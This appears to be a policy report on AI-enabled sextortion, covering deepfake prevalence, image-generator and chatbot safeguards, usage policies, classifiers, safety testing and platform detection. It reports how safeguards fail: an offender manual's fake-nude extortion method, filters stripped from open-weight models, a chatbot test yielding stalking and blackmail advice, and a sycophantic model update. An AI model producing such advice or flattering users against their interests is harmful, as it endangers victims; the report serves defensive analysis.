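An offender may not have to make a fake image to threaten someone with one. Of the victims Thorn surveyed, 24% had faced a threat to impersonate them with fake accounts or fake nudes, but only 1% knew that the offender had done so. Victims who knew the offender in person reported this threat more often (32%) than those who knew the offender only online (21%). Thorn's published figures combine fake accounts with fake nudes, so the share who faced a threat of fake nudes alone must be lower.

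### How many cases involve a fake?

The table compares three other figures with the share of victims in Thorn's sextortion survey who reported a deepfake. The 11% comes from a 2024 analysis by Thorn and NCMEC that *AI Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* cites. The 6% comes from Thorn's *Deepfake Nudes & Young People* (2025), which uses the same survey as Thorn's sextortion report.

| Group | Involvement of a fake | Share |
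|---|---|---|
| 285 young victims of sextortion | The offender made a deepfake nude of them | 13% |
| Reports of financial sextortion with identifiable tactics | The threats used fabricated sexual images of the child | 11% |
| Reports to Britain's Report Remove service | Someone had altered the picture digitally, whether or not for blackmail | 21% |
| 1,200 Americans aged 13 to 20 | Someone had made a deepfake nude of them, for any reason | 6% |

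The first two figures are similar, although one comes from a survey and the other from reports, so about one in eight or nine is a reasonable estimate for young victims up to 2024. Some of the fabricated images may have been made with ordinary editing software, which would make the share involving AI lower, but image generators have since become better and easier to use.

The 21% is a poor guide to blackmail because it covers every kind of report to the service. The Internet Watch Foundation has heard from girls whose pictures extortionists had altered to make them appear naked. The girls were terrified that parents or friends would see the images. The foundation also describes at least two deepfake videos reported by young people, apparently made from ordinary clothed selfies. The young people left no comments with their reports, so it isn't clear whether anyone had threatened them.

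The foundation found 3,443 AI-generated videos of child sexual abuse in 2025, up from 13 the year before. Its analysts probably miss some, because they label material as AI-generated only when the source or the file's data indicates this. The increase shows how quickly realistic video has become available, but the figures cover CSAM in general and don't measure sextortion. Girls appeared in 97% of the AI images where analysts recorded the child's sex, whereas boys and girls in Thorn's survey were equally likely to say that an extortionist had made a deepfake of them (14% each).

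Thorn's deepfake survey didn't ask victims what the creator wanted, but 24 respondents admitted making a deepfake nude of someone else. Their reasons included curiosity, sexual pleasure, revenge and a dare. Many fakes of teenagers probably come from people their own age who don't plan to blackmail anyone. But the 13% of sextortion victims whose cases involved deepfakes amount to about 3% of everyone surveyed, roughly half the share who said someone had made a deepfake of them. If the two groups overlap, blackmail is a common use of these images, but Thorn hasn't published how much they overlap.

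### From a fake picture to a real one

A fake can be enough to coerce a victim into sending a real image. The victim may send one because a single private picture seems better than a convincing fake sent to the whole school. The offender then has an image the victim can't truthfully say is fake, and he can use it to demand more. Offenders also use fakes to demand money or sensitive information.

In February 2024, the Internet Watch Foundation downloaded a text manual of more than 210 pages on extorting images from children. Its author recommended turning a less revealing picture that a child had sent into a fake nude, then using the fake to demand real ones, and claimed to have successfully blackmailed 13-year-old girls. We can't tell from one manual how many offenders work this way, and the method still required some contact and a first picture. But a child who refused to send a nude, and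 sent something that seemed harmless, may still face a threat.

Intervention is urgent when an offender demands a real picture in exchange for deleting a fake. The victim may not have shared anything intimate yet, and complying would give the offender much more leverage.

### What investigators lose

*Traces of Abuse*, a position paper for a security and privacy symposium in August 2026, examines how fakes affect police evidence. In forensic science, a trace is anything a person's presence or actions leave behind, such as a fingerprint or a login record. The researchers wrote four scenarios based on earlier studies and reported cases, then compared the traces an offender would leave with and without generative AI.

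| Offence | Traces without AI | With a synthetic image |
|---|---|---|
| A former partner publishes a sexual video | The room, the offender's body and data in the file | Anyone with ordinary photos of the victim could have made it |
| Sextortion | Conversations and account details on several platforms | Shorter contact, perhaps on one platform |
| Secret filming | A hidden camera, fingerprints or security footage | The offender never has to be near the victim |
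| Sending unwanted nudes | The same picture turning up in several cases | Little change, though a synthetic picture can hide who sent it |

In sextortion, a shorter conversation gives the offender fewer chances to reveal something about himself. Police also lose the opportunity to compare different platforms' records on him, since each platform collects and stores different details at registration.

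AI does create new evidence. The service that generated the picture may have payment records and the photograph the offender uploaded, and his device may hold the software and the finished fake. But investigators usually need to identify a suspect before they can find any of this, so it can help to prove a case but is much less useful for working out who the offender is. *Traces of Abuse* concludes that AI helps abusers overall.

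The reasoning is persuasive, but the researchers didn't analyse any case files, so they can't show how many investigations have failed for this reason. A blackmailer with a fake would also still have to make threats, and those leave a record, as Ayomide's messages to the Canadian teenager did. If he demands a real image, the conversation may become as long as in an older case.

Victims and the people helping them should also try to work out where the original photograph came from, because its source can narrow the list of suspects. In the former-partner scenario, the victim had posted many pictures publicly, so almost anyone is a possible suspect. If the offender used a picture that only 30 classmates could see, the list is far shorter.

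### Does it help that the picture is fake?

Some people think a fake does less harm because the victim can deny it. In Thorn's deepfake survey, 9% of respondents said deepfake nudes don't harm the person shown, and their most common reason was that the images aren't real. A 16-year-old girl said the panic would end "as soon as everyone knows it's a deep fake".

A victim has no quick way to convince everyone that a fabricated image is fake. The Internet Watch Foundation says its analysts can often recognise certain images as synthetic only because they know the child in them. A parent or classmate has much less to judge by. A 15-year-old girl in Thorn's survey pointed out that victims can't simply deny a picture that has their face on it.

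Like her, 84% of respondents thought deepfake nudes harm the person shown. A quarter of those who explained why mentioned that viewers believe the pictures are real. Even among those who saw no harm, or thought it depended on the situation, 40% said they would be more likely to see harm if viewers believed the picture was real.

Fear of not being believed can also stop a victim from asking for help. Thorn lists it, along with shame and self-blame, among the reasons victims of image-based abuse stay silent. In its survey, 62% of people who had never been the subject of a deepfake nude expected to tell a parent or trusted relative if it happened, but only 34% of the 82 actual victims had done so. Similarly, 53% of non-victims expected to go to the police, but only 21% of victims had. Thorn didn't ask victims in the survey why they had kept quiet, and people may overestimate how likely they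 would be to seek help.

In one survey, 48% of deepfake victims aged 13 to 17 had told their parents, compared with 23% of sextortion victims, though the deepfake group included only 45 people. Young people may find it easier to tell a parent about a picture they never took. However, not all of the deepfake victims were being blackmailed, and a threat could have made it harder for them to speak.

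Convincing people that an image is fake doesn't remove the humiliation. One girl, whose classmates made nude images of her when she was 14, said a fake brought "the same shame and the same guilt" as a real photograph. In sextortion, the fear also starts before anyone else has seen the picture, when the victim has nobody to deny it to. An adult who believes the victim immediately can take away some of the offender's power. But Thorn warns against basing support on a victim never having taken a photo, because this implies that those who did deserve less help.

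As fakes become common, victims may find it easier to deny real pictures, which would weaken a blackmailer's hold over them. But the same doubt can help abusers. The Internet Watch Foundation warns that defendants may claim genuine recordings of abuse are AI-generated, though such arguments are still rare in these cases.

Synthetic CSAM also does harm whether or not viewers believe it is real. Offenders have trained image models on pictures of real abuse, including those of a survivor, now in her twenties, whom the foundation calls Olivia. Police must spend time working out whether a picture shows a child in danger, which delays help for children who are. *AI Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* rejects the claim that such images could give people with a sexual interest in children a harmless substitute. That claim is irrelevant to sextortion because a real person always receives the threat.

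### Safeguards in image generators

Developers can start by removing CSAM from a model's training data and preventing the model from combining what it learns from innocent pictures of children with what it learns from adult pornography. Not all of them do this. In 2023, a researcher found links to CSAM in a widely used collection of five billion captioned images. The collection has since been cleaned up, but early versions of one popular image model had already been trained on data that included illegal material.

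*AI Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* cites research that suggests careful screening also makes a model harder to alter for harmful purposes later. But screening doesn't affect older open-weight models that people have already downloaded, and a determined person can retrain a screened model. Removing CSAM also doesn't protect adults, because a model trained on legal pornography may still be able to fabricate a nude image of an adult woman.

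A company that runs an image generator on its own servers can refuse requests, check each picture before the user receives it, and keep records. The records seem to deter some offenders. The Internet Watch Foundation found dark-web forums whose members advised against using such services to make child sexual abuse material because the activity might be traceable, and some forums banned people who tried.

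Blocking is incomplete, however. In January 2026, an offender shared 16 images that he said came from a mainstream commercial service. Three were illegal in Britain and the foundation would consider another eight exploitative, though it couldn't verify how he had made the images. Users of open-weight models can remove the filter, and no company keeps a record.

Provenance marks record that a picture is AI-generated, often in data attached to the file. They could help a victim show that a nude is fake and help police decide which cases are most urgent. But people can often remove this data, and someone running an open-weight model has no reason to add it, so a missing mark is not evidence that a picture is real. Even if the mark survives, an offender can still use the picture to threaten someone.

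"Nudify" services, which turn photographs of clothed people into fake nudes, are an easier target because they have little or no legitimate use. In February 2026, the Internet Watch Foundation, NCMEC and five other organisations called on governments to prohibit them and make them inaccessible everywhere. If one country bans them, people there can still use services based elsewhere, so app stores, search engines and social media companies also need to stop directing people to them.

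Thorn's survey suggests that a ban on nudify services could matter, although only 24 of the young people surveyed admitted making deepfake nudes. Of these, 70% had downloaded the app they used from their device's app store, 71% had learned about the technology through social media and 53% through a search engine. Some had used general image-editing apps, which a ban might not cover. Removing the obvious services would still make it harder for a teenager to produce a fake on impulse, but it would do little about a blackmailer who already has an open-weight model on his own computer.

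## How do AI developers keep their models from helping?

AI developers forbid sextortion in their usage policies, train their models to refuse requests for it, and use classifiers to check users' requests and the models' answers. They also review suspicious accounts, ban offenders and report some cases to the authorities. These safeguards work best when a user openly asks a model to write a threat. The flirtation that comes before a threat is much harder to stop, because the same words are harmless in most conversations.

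### What the policies forbid

A usage policy is the set of rules people accept when they use a company's AI. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, prohibit "grooming, sextortion or any form of conduct based child sexual abuse". Anthropic's *Usage Policy* forbids facilitating "sextortion, or any other form of exploitation of a minor".

Anthropic and OpenAI use the word "sextortion" only for victims under 18, but their other rules cover adults too. Anthropic prohibits extortion and threats to share non-consensual intimate images. OpenAI has broader bans on "threats, intimidation, harassment, or defamation" and on "non-consensual intimate content".

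Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) covers child sexual exploitation and intimidation but doesn't mention extortion. Google's *Content and Abuse Program Policy* defines the sextortion of a child as blackmail using "real or alleged access to a child's intimate images", which includes cases where the offender is bluffing about having images.

Meta's *Llama 3 Acceptable Use Policy*, which applies to an older open-weight model, also leaves out extortion. Meta's clearest definition is in *Adult Sexual Exploitation*, which covers threats of exposure to get "money, favors or intimate imagery". That rule applies to what people do on Facebook, but not to what Meta's AI models write.

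| Policy | Exploitation of minors | Threats against adults | False identities |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Names grooming and sextortion | Threats, intimidation, non-consensual intimate content | Deceit, scams, impersonation |
| Anthropic | Names grooming and sextortion | Extortion, threats to share intimate images | Fake personas, passing AI off as human |
| Google (generative AI) | Child sexual abuse or exploitation | Intimidation, non-consensual intimate imagery | Scams, deceptive impersonation |
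| Meta (Llama 3) | Exploitation of children | Threatening, harassment, sexual solicitation | Impersonation, passing AI output off as human |

A blackmailer would break all of these rules, whether or not they use the word "sextortion". Naming the crime still matters, because a company is more likely to write tests and train classifiers for a harm it has named. *Invisible No More* (McGlynn, McDermott and colleagues, 2026), a British report on chatbots and violence against women and girls, argues that a company's rules for its model show which harms it has recognised as needing control.

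### Teaching a model to refuse

A usage policy sets rules for people and does not by itself change how the model behaves. Stanford CRFM's *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024) distinguishes usage policies from model behaviour policies, which set out how the model should respond. For example, many developers train their models to be polite without forbidding users to generate rude text.

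Developers first choose what data to train the model on. OpenAI's *Keeping users safe in the age of AI* (2025) describes filtering child sexual abuse material (CSAM) and other child sexual exploitation material out of training data. Filtering is less effective against written coercion, because flattery, guilt and pressure appear in many novels, advice columns and ordinary conversations. A model that had never learned about these tactics would also be unable to help a victim recognise them.

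The developer then fine-tunes the model, which means training it further on examples of good answers. These can include a refusal to write a threat and a helpful reply to someone who has received one. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate the model's answers, and training makes the model more likely to give the kinds of answer they prefer. Testers known as red teams try to get harmful answers out of the model so the developer can correct weaknesses before release.

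This training gives the model a strong tendency to refuse, but doesn't guarantee that it will. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that, in tests that tried to get round the models' safeguards against helping with hacking, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The newer model still failed to refuse about one request in 12, although other safeguards might have stopped those requests. Refusal rates for sextortion could be higher or lower.

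Rewarding a model for answers that people like can also make it too agreeable. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users, validated their doubts and fuelled their anger. The company began withdrawing the update three days later. McGlynn and colleagues explain that a reward based on user feedback had overwhelmed the safeguards against this behaviour. A man who is furious with a former girlfriend needs a model that will disagree with him, even if he would give a higher rating to one that agreed.

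### Checks on messages and accounts

A classifier can check a request before the model answers it and check the answer before the user receives it. The service can then block the answer or flag the account. Anthropic tells users that a blocked answer doesn't by itself mean they have broken the rules, a sensible caution given how often classifiers make mistakes. Pictures need separate checks, and OpenAI's *Deployment safety* lists a classifier for CSAM images.

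Account reviewers look for patterns over a longer period. One flirtatious chat is weak evidence of a scam, but an account used to write to dozens of strangers as the same young woman is probably part of one. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* describes how the company's investigators use detection tools, information from partners and public sources to establish what the user was doing and, where the evidence allows, who the user is. The company then bans the accounts involved and uses the findings to improve its classifiers and policies.

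Penalties can be milder than a ban. Anthropic may warn users, slow down or limit their access, or suspend them. OpenAI lets people appeal if they think it has made a mistake, which matters because someone researching sextortion may have a history that looks suspicious.

A banned offender can try another company's chatbot, so developers also need to share what they find. Anthropic passes relevant findings to governments and other investigators. It also belongs to the Tech Coalition, an industry alliance against online child sexual exploitation. According to Anthropic's *Child safety guidance for developers*, the alliance runs a free programme for smaller companies that includes support on financial sextortion.

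The same guidance recommends the Internet Watch Foundation's hash lists of known abuse images. For text, details of an offender's accounts and methods are likely to be more useful to another company than the exact wording of his messages, which he can easily change.

OpenAI reports apparent CSAM and other child sexual abuse conduct to NCMEC. Anthropic notifies the authorities of CSAM, activity that helps someone produce or distribute it, and signs that a minor may be at imminent risk of sexual abuse or exploitation. Neither company's usage policy includes the same commitment for adult victims.

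Many people use a model through another company's app, where safeguards can also fail. OpenAI's *Build with child safety in mind* advises app developers to consider grooming and sexual extortion as early as possible, especially if their products support messaging or image editing. Anthropic requires public-facing chatbots to disclose that they are AI, at least at the start of each session or in the product itself. The operators of the fake dating apps hid this, so the requirement protects people only if the AI developer also checks what its customers have built.

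### Why the same words can be innocent or dangerous

The three requests below are invented.

| Request | What it reveals | What a good model should do |
|---|---|---|
| A man wants a message threatening to send his ex-girlfriend's nude photos to her employer unless she pays | The purpose is explicit | Refuse, and also refuse to write a milder version |
| A man wants a flirtatious reply to a woman he met on a dating app | Probably nothing sinister, though a blackmailer could ask for the same thing | Help, unless there are signs that she is under 18 or that he is deceiving or pressuring her |
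| A boy pastes in a threat he has received and asks what to do | The words are coercive, but he is the target | Help at once, without blaming him, and encourage him to contact a trusted adult or a support service |

In the first case, the model shouldn't offer to make the message more polite, because sending it would still be a crime. It can tell the man that carrying out his plan would do serious harm and suggest that he delete the pictures. If the target were a child, the developer should also review the account and report what it finds.

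Most people who ask for help with flirting are shy, inexperienced or writing in a second language, so refusing them all would be unreasonable. But some conduct is recognisably harmful even when it is unclear whether the user plans blackmail. If a woman has declined to send a man a nude picture, the model should refuse to help him ask again. It should also refuse to help him deceive her by posing as someone else.

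A crude classifier could confuse the last two cases, blocking the boy and allowing the offender, because the boy's message contains a deadline and a threat of exposure while the offender's earlier flirtation contains neither. Blocking the boy may convince him that he has done something wrong when he has found the courage to ask for help. The classifier's decision therefore needs to depend on who wrote the threat, who received it and what the user wants to do next.

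McGlynn and colleagues point out that classifiers that check messages one at a time can miss harm that develops over a conversation, as the filters did with Gressel and colleagues' romance-baiting dialogues. For example, a user might ask for a profile description on Monday, a translated compliment on Tuesday and a reply to a hesitant stranger on Wednesday. Someone who saw all three requests, and could tell that the profile was false, might recognise preparation for a scam, but a classifier that checked only the compliment would find no sign of it.

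Considering more of the conversation would help classifiers, but they cannot detect a purpose that the user never reveals. McGlynn and colleagues recommend systems that can track how a conversation escalates. In *Path to Astra*, which mainly concerns hacking, OpenAI says it has improved its safeguards' ability to use context from several conversations.

Safeguards also become outdated. McGlynn and colleagues describe organised communities that look for weaknesses in AI systems and share what they find. One of their interviewees from the technology industry argued that companies need strong monitoring after release because they can't foresee every form gender-based violence might take.

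### Coercion by partners

A partner or former partner who already has the pictures may not need any of the help that a foreign scammer wants. He also writes to one person rather than dozens, so a review for mass deception would miss him.

Some chatbots have given harmful advice even when the danger was obvious. McGlynn and colleagues describe a test in which investigators asked a mainstream chatbot for advice on stalking a former partner, and it set out stages of escalation that included blackmail with nude pictures. Staff at Refuge, a British domestic abuse charity, also obtained harmful advice on stalking and harassment when they tested chatbots. These tests show that serious failures happen, but they don't measure how often.

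McGlynn and colleagues also criticise how companies rank their rules. OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, puts child safety among the rules that no user or app developer can override. In the December 2025 version they examined, the rule against harassing people ranked lower, and explicit instructions could override it as long as the context didn't violate other principles. The researchers want companies to treat sexual harassment, coercive control and non-consensual sexual content as seriously as child safety.

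Developers have reason to allow some flexibility with insulting or abusive text, because a comedian may want an insulting joke and a woman collecting evidence for a court may need help organising abusive messages. No comparable reason exists for helping someone threaten to expose a real person's intimate pictures. Developers could prohibit that absolutely, for victims of any age, without banning every harsh or sexual conversation between adults.

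xAI instructs its chatbot, Grok, to assume good intent and to refuse certain prohibited activities only when the user's intent is clear. This avoids insulting innocent users, but a controlling partner may never make his intent clear. McGlynn and colleagues recommend judging requests by their likely consequences and the relationship between the people involved. That would catch more indirect requests but make refusals harder for users to predict.

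The way companies divide work among teams can make these gaps worse. Sextortion could fall to the team for fraud, harassment, child safety or adult sexual content, and each may leave it to the others. One industry interviewee told McGlynn and colleagues that staff working on such problems often have to argue with "four domain experts", each committed to their own subject.

The researchers propose a separate category for violence against women and girls, with its own tests and specialist advice. This would help with partner coercion, but by itself it could leave out the boys who make up most of the reported victims of financial sextortion. A category for sextortion would cover women, girls and boys, with separate tests for coercion by strangers and by partners.

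Their report relies largely on published rules, earlier investigations and interviews, so it is better evidence of what companies have publicly overlooked than of what they do internally, which may include safeguards they keep secret. Academic research is also limited. The researchers reviewed more than 2,300 studies and found only 12 on chatbots and violence against women and girls. Half of those examined a single companion app, and nine used data from 2023 or earlier.

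### What developers lose by refusing too much

A model that refuses too readily turns away people with good reasons to discuss sextortion, including teachers, police officers and parents. When Anthropic released Fable 5.1 in September 2026, it said its classifiers would continue to block some harmless requests about hacking as a precaution. Blocking harmless requests about sextortion would be more dangerous, because the person blocked may be a frightened victim.

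Developers also have to keep educational information available. Google allows exceptions to its policy for educational, documentary, scientific or artistic purposes. According to TechBriefly's *Meta updates AI chatbot guidelines for child safety* (2025), Meta permitted its chatbots to discuss child sexual abuse in academic, educational or clinical contexts, and defined "discuss" as "providing information without visualization".

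That definition works better for pictures than for text, since a blackmail message contains no visualisation either. It is more useful to distinguish between explaining a tactic and producing something an offender could send. For example, a chatbot can explain to a teacher why a deadline makes a teenager panic without writing a ready-made threat.

Even protective information could help an abuser, because advice on avoiding a stalker has to describe what stalkers do. McGlynn and colleagues suggest that chatbots direct people to specialist services instead. But Refuge told the researchers that chatbots had begun sending its helpline many people who needed a different organisation, leaving its staff to sort through the calls. A victim who gets only a telephone number may also give up before reaching anyone.

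Privacy is the other main objection to closer monitoring. People tell chatbots about their health, relationships and sexual experiences, and most of them have done nothing wrong. One industry interviewee told McGlynn and colleagues that his company treats messages to its chatbot as private. He said "aside from CSAM scanning, there's no direct scanning" for violations that would reach his team.

This leaves adult sextortion almost entirely to the model's own refusals. But having employees read every intimate conversation would be a serious intrusion, and a teenager who feared it might not ask for help. A reasonable compromise is to check conversations automatically and have people review them only when several signs point to abuse. Developers should also tell users plainly when a conversation may lead to a report, since a child in danger may welcome a report or be frightened by one.

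### What published safety tests measure

Developers publish many of their safety results in system cards, which describe how they tested a model and which safeguards they added. In the July 2026 card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic reported that the model responded harmlessly to a high proportion of single harmful requests, and that its rate of wrongly refusing harmless requests was among the lowest among recent models. The tests covered the company's usage policy, child safety, users' wellbeing, and bias and integrity.

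Results for other models were less consistent. Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 performed similarly to earlier models on much of the usage policy, but Anthropic found room for improvement in some areas of child safety. It largely addressed these problems by changing the instructions its own chat service gives the model. An app developer who writes different instructions wouldn't automatically get the same protection. In September, Anthropic described Mythos 5.1's results as mixed compared with Mythos 5's.

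Tests of longer conversations come closer to how coercion develops. For Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic updated a set of these tests on tracking and surveillance, which matter in abusive relationships. But a model could refuse to help track someone's phone and still help a user pressure that person emotionally.

A high overall score can hide a weakness in sextortion. Suppose a child-safety test contains 1,000 harmful requests, of which 20 involve sextortion. A model that refused half of the sextortion requests and all the others would refuse 990 in total and score 99%. Outsiders could notice the problem only if the developer published the sextortion results separately.

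xAI's tests had a wider gap. McGlynn and colleagues found that the company had measured refusals for weapons, hacking, self-harm and CSAM. They saw no indication that it had tested for help with grooming, stalking or image-based harassment. A refusal to describe child abuse reveals little about how the same chatbot would answer a jealous husband.

They recommend that developers publish refusal rates for each of these harms, using tests that include subtle requests and requests that gradually become worse. For sextortion, the tests should also separate adult victims from minors and cover several languages. Developers should also report how often the model wrongly refuses to help a victim, because a model could achieve a perfect refusal rate by refusing any discussion of the subject.

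OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings". This refers to tests of whether the model itself behaves as intended, but it applies equally to misuse. A model may refuse every request to write a threat in an English test and still write one in another language.

### What remains when anyone can download the model

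Most of these safeguards depend on the developer running the model. With an open-weight model, that responsibility passes to whoever downloads it.

| Safeguard | On the developer's service | On a private computer |
|---|---|---|
| Usage policy | The developer can enforce it | The licence may include one, but the developer can't see violations |
| Trained refusals | The developer can keep improving them | They come with the model, but further training can weaken them |
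| Classifiers | They can check every request and answer | They operate only if the person running the model installs them |
| Account review and bans | Investigators can look for patterns and close accounts | The developer has no account to review or close |
| Reports to authorities | The developer can report what it detects | The developer detects nothing to report |

Some licences don't prohibit harmful uses. Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026) describes a model that Meta released in August for people to run on their own machines. It comes under Apache 2.0, a standard software licence that, unlike Llama 3's terms, has no list of forbidden uses. Blackmail is a crime under any licence, and an offender willing to commit it is unlikely to be deterred by a contract.

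Running a model privately can also protect privacy. A support service could use one to organise victims' messages without sending them to an AI company, and Hugging Face recommends Muse Glimmer for applications where privacy matters. Open-weight models aren't always unsupervised, because companies that host them for others can add their own classifiers and close abusive accounts.

A developer can affect every copy of an open-weight model only before releasing it. At that stage, it can test how easily further training would weaken the model's refusals, and delay the release if they weaken too easily. But tests for dangerous knowledge are a poor guide to the risk of sextortion, because winning someone's trust takes no secret information. A model that can write a convincing love letter already has most of the ability an offender would want in the period before he makes a threat.

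## How can messaging platforms detect and interrupt sextortion?

A messaging platform can keep a suspicious stranger away from a teenager, warn the teenager before he sends a nude picture, and look for threats once the blackmail has begun. The first two measures matter more, because once the picture is sent, the platform cannot guarantee that the offender has no copy. Companies have published some figures on how people respond to warnings, but not on how much sextortion the warnings prevent.

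### Where contact and threats happen

Cybertip.ca's *Harm is happening behind closed chats* describes a survey of nearly 1,300 Canadian teenagers who had experienced online sexual violence, a broader category than sextortion. About nine in ten had been harmed in private messages.

Offenders often contact a victim on one service and make the threat on another. eSafety's *Periodic notice Report 3*, which covers the second half of 2025, draws on 2,206 sextortion complaints and on answers the regulator required from large technology companies. Tinder was the most common place of first contact, with 162 complaints, followed by Instagram with 73. Threats most often arrived on WhatsApp (596 complaints) and Telegram (547). Children most often named TikTok as the place of first contact, and Telegram, iMessage and Snapchat as the places where they were threatened.

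These numbers don't rank services by risk, since many people didn't say where the contact began, and popular services appear often partly because they have more users. But they suggest that the company best placed to prevent the crime may never see the threat.

### Keeping strangers away from teenagers

The simplest safeguard is to stop unknown adults from messaging teenagers. Meta has used a narrower version that targets suspected sextortion accounts. In 2024, according to techyes' *Meta nigeria financial sextortion scam*, the company said it would hide the "Message" button on teenagers' profiles from these accounts, even if they were already connected to the teenager. It would also send their messages to a hidden requests folder and show a safety notice to anyone already talking to one.

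Other services let the message through and attach a warning. When someone unfamiliar messages a user aged 13 to 17, Discord alerts the user and offers to block the sender. Snap warns teenagers about people they share no friends with, people others have blocked or reported, and people in regions where the teenager doesn't usually have contacts.

Snap's warnings had little visible effect. Of the Australian teenagers who received one, 99.64% went on to open the message and 0.30% clicked the option to report or block the sender. These figures may understate the warnings' effect, because many of the senders were probably harmless and a teenager who read the message but didn't answer wouldn't be counted in the 0.30%.

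Meta's results can't be compared directly with Snap's, because Meta's figure is a count and Snap's is a percentage. Value the Markets' *Meta launches new teen safety features, removes 635,000 accounts that sexualize children* repeats the company's statement that teenagers who had seen its safety notice blocked over a million accounts and reported a further million. A million blocks would be a response rate of 5% if Meta showed the notice 20 million times, but only 0.2%, slightly lower than Snap's, if it showed the notice 500 million times.

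Default settings, such as hiding friend and follower lists from strangers, can protect teenagers without relying on their judgement in the middle of a flirtation. Ayomide sent the Canadian boy a screenshot of the boy's TikTok followers to prove that he knew whom to contact, and he couldn't have taken it if the list had been hidden from him. Hiding the list doesn't help against a classmate, who already knows the victim's friends, and there is no good measurement of how many threats it prevents.

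Since December 2025, Australia has also required some social media platforms to take reasonable steps to prevent children under 16 from having accounts. The rule covers Instagram, Facebook and Snapchat, but not WhatsApp, iMessage or Discord. It does not protect the young men who make most of the complaints.

### Finding the offender's account

A platform can often recognise a blackmailer's account without reading its messages. It can check how old the account is, how many strangers the account has followed, how many of them have blocked it, and whether it shares a device or phone number with accounts the platform has already removed. None of these signs is proof by itself, but several together justify a review.

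Some companies also look at the words people use outside private conversations. Snap blocks search terms and usernames that suggest sextortion. WhatsApp looks for related phrases in its public channels, and WhatsApp and Discord try to identify whole communities involved in the crime.

Meta now removes suspected sextortion accounts in large numbers. Axios' *Meta takes down 63K romance scammer accounts* (2024) reported that the company announced the removal of 63,000 accounts in July 2024. Meta (2026) announced on 4 December that it had worked with law enforcement to remove over 1.8 million accounts in three months, or roughly 20,000 a day.

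The increase could reflect better detection, more offenders or the same offenders opening new accounts. In the 2024 operation, Meta linked a network of 2,500 of the accounts to about 20 people, or about 125 each. Antigone Davis, the company's head of safety, told reporters at the time that people would try to return after Meta removed them. A more useful figure would be how many accounts Meta had closed before their users obtained a picture.

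Platforms can also remove accounts that teach people how to commit sextortion. According to a Turkish newspaper's summary of an AP investigation (Cengiz, 2026, *Sosyal medya devleri istismarcılara kalkan oldu*), many TikTok accounts offered methods, tools and ready-made scripts to blackmailers and other scammers. Some had hundreds of thousands of likes. Encryption doesn't prevent platforms from finding these posts, because they are public.

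### Recognising a nude picture on the phone

Several companies now check for nudity on the user's own device. The process when someone sends a picture is roughly this:

1. The user chooses a picture, which the phone can read like any other file.
2. A small classifier on the phone estimates how likely it is that the picture contains nudity.
3. If the estimate is above a set level, the app shows a warning and asks whether the user really wants to send it.
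4. If the user goes ahead, the app encrypts the picture and sends it.

The recipient's phone decrypts the picture, runs a similar check and blurs it if necessary. The recipient can then decide whether to look.

A nudity classifier can work with end-to-end encryption because encryption protects a picture while it travels between two phones. Each phone must have a readable copy to display the picture. The classifier can check that copy on the phone without sending the result anywhere, so the company doesn't learn that the user has a nude picture.

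Blurring an unrequested nude reduces the pressure it creates, and the warning interrupts a teenager who is about to send one back. The pause is useful because financial blackmailers depend on speed, but it is less likely to stop someone who has trusted the other person for months.

Meta has published some results for its version, which is on by default for teenagers. According to Neowin's *Meta removes 635,000 Instagram and Facebook accounts posing threat to child safety*, 99% of people had left the protection on. In June 2025, more than 40% of blurred pictures in direct messages stayed blurred. In May, people warned about forwarding a suspected nude decided not to around 45% of the time.

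The last figure is encouraging, but some of those people would have changed their minds anyway. Meta could measure the warning's effect by comparing users who saw it with similar users who didn't, though withholding a safety feature from teenagers for an experiment would be hard to justify. It could instead compare two different warnings. None of these figures measures how many of the people involved were dealing with a blackmailer.

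Apple's equivalent, Communication Safety, checks pictures and video messages in iMessage and FaceTime. eSafety points out that it is on by default only when the phone has an accurate age for a child. Other users have to turn on a similar feature themselves. Communication Safety detects only nudity, so it can't recognise a written threat, and it doesn't help if the offender obtained the picture on another service.

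### Looking for threats in the text

A language classifier scores how closely a message or conversation resembles sextortion, and the platform can send those with high scores to a human reviewer. Financial blackmailers reuse phrases so often that financial sextortion should be one of the easier kinds of abuse to recognise. Companies can learn these phrases from specialists. eSafety's *Log 207 Document Set* (2026) notes that Meta has expanded its lists of terms with material from NCMEC and Thorn.

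Few of the services eSafety examined looked for sextortion in private messages before someone reported it.

| Service (eSafety, July–December 2025) | Language analysis for sextortion | Other safeguard or gap |
|---|---|---|
| iMessage | None | Blurs nudity, by default only for children with an accurate age setting |
| WhatsApp | Reported messages and public channels | No reporting category for sextortion |
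| Messenger and Instagram Direct | Reported messages and public chats | New tools to detect grooming |
| Snapchat | Reported messages only | Warns teenagers about some senders |
| Discord | None, after dropping a trial | Warns teenagers about unfamiliar senders |
| Google Messages, Chat and Meet | None | Complicated reporting form in Google Messages |
| Microsoft Teams | None | Tool to detect live child sexual abuse in video calls |

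Encryption only partly explains this. Teams doesn't encrypt messages end to end by default, and parts of Discord and Snapchat don't either. Google analysed language to detect sextortion on YouTube, and Microsoft did the same on Xbox, so both already had some of the technology.

Meta has since begun using classifiers built on large language models to look for grooming in Instagram's private messages without waiting for a report, and eSafety says the company has recently started extending them to sextortion. Unlike a list of phrases, a large language model can take account of who is speaking and what was said earlier. Meta has not yet shown how often these classifiers are right.

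Discord said it dropped its trial because the tool wasn't accurate enough. eSafety criticises the company for not committing to improve or reintroduce the tool. Both positions are understandable, because even a very good classifier produces mostly false alarms when the crime it is designed to detect is rare.

### Why most alarms would be false

Suppose a platform carries 10 million conversations, 100 of which are sextortion. Its classifier catches 99% of those and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. These numbers are invented, and few real classifiers would do so well.

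| Invented example | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sextortion | 99 | 1 | 100 |
| Other conversations | about 10,000 | about 9,989,900 | 9,999,900 |
| All conversations | about 10,100 | about 9,989,900 | 10,000,000 |

About 1% of the flagged conversations (99 of 10,099) are sextortion. The classifier wrongly flags only one in 1,000 harmless conversations, but there are almost 100,000 harmless conversations for every case of sextortion.

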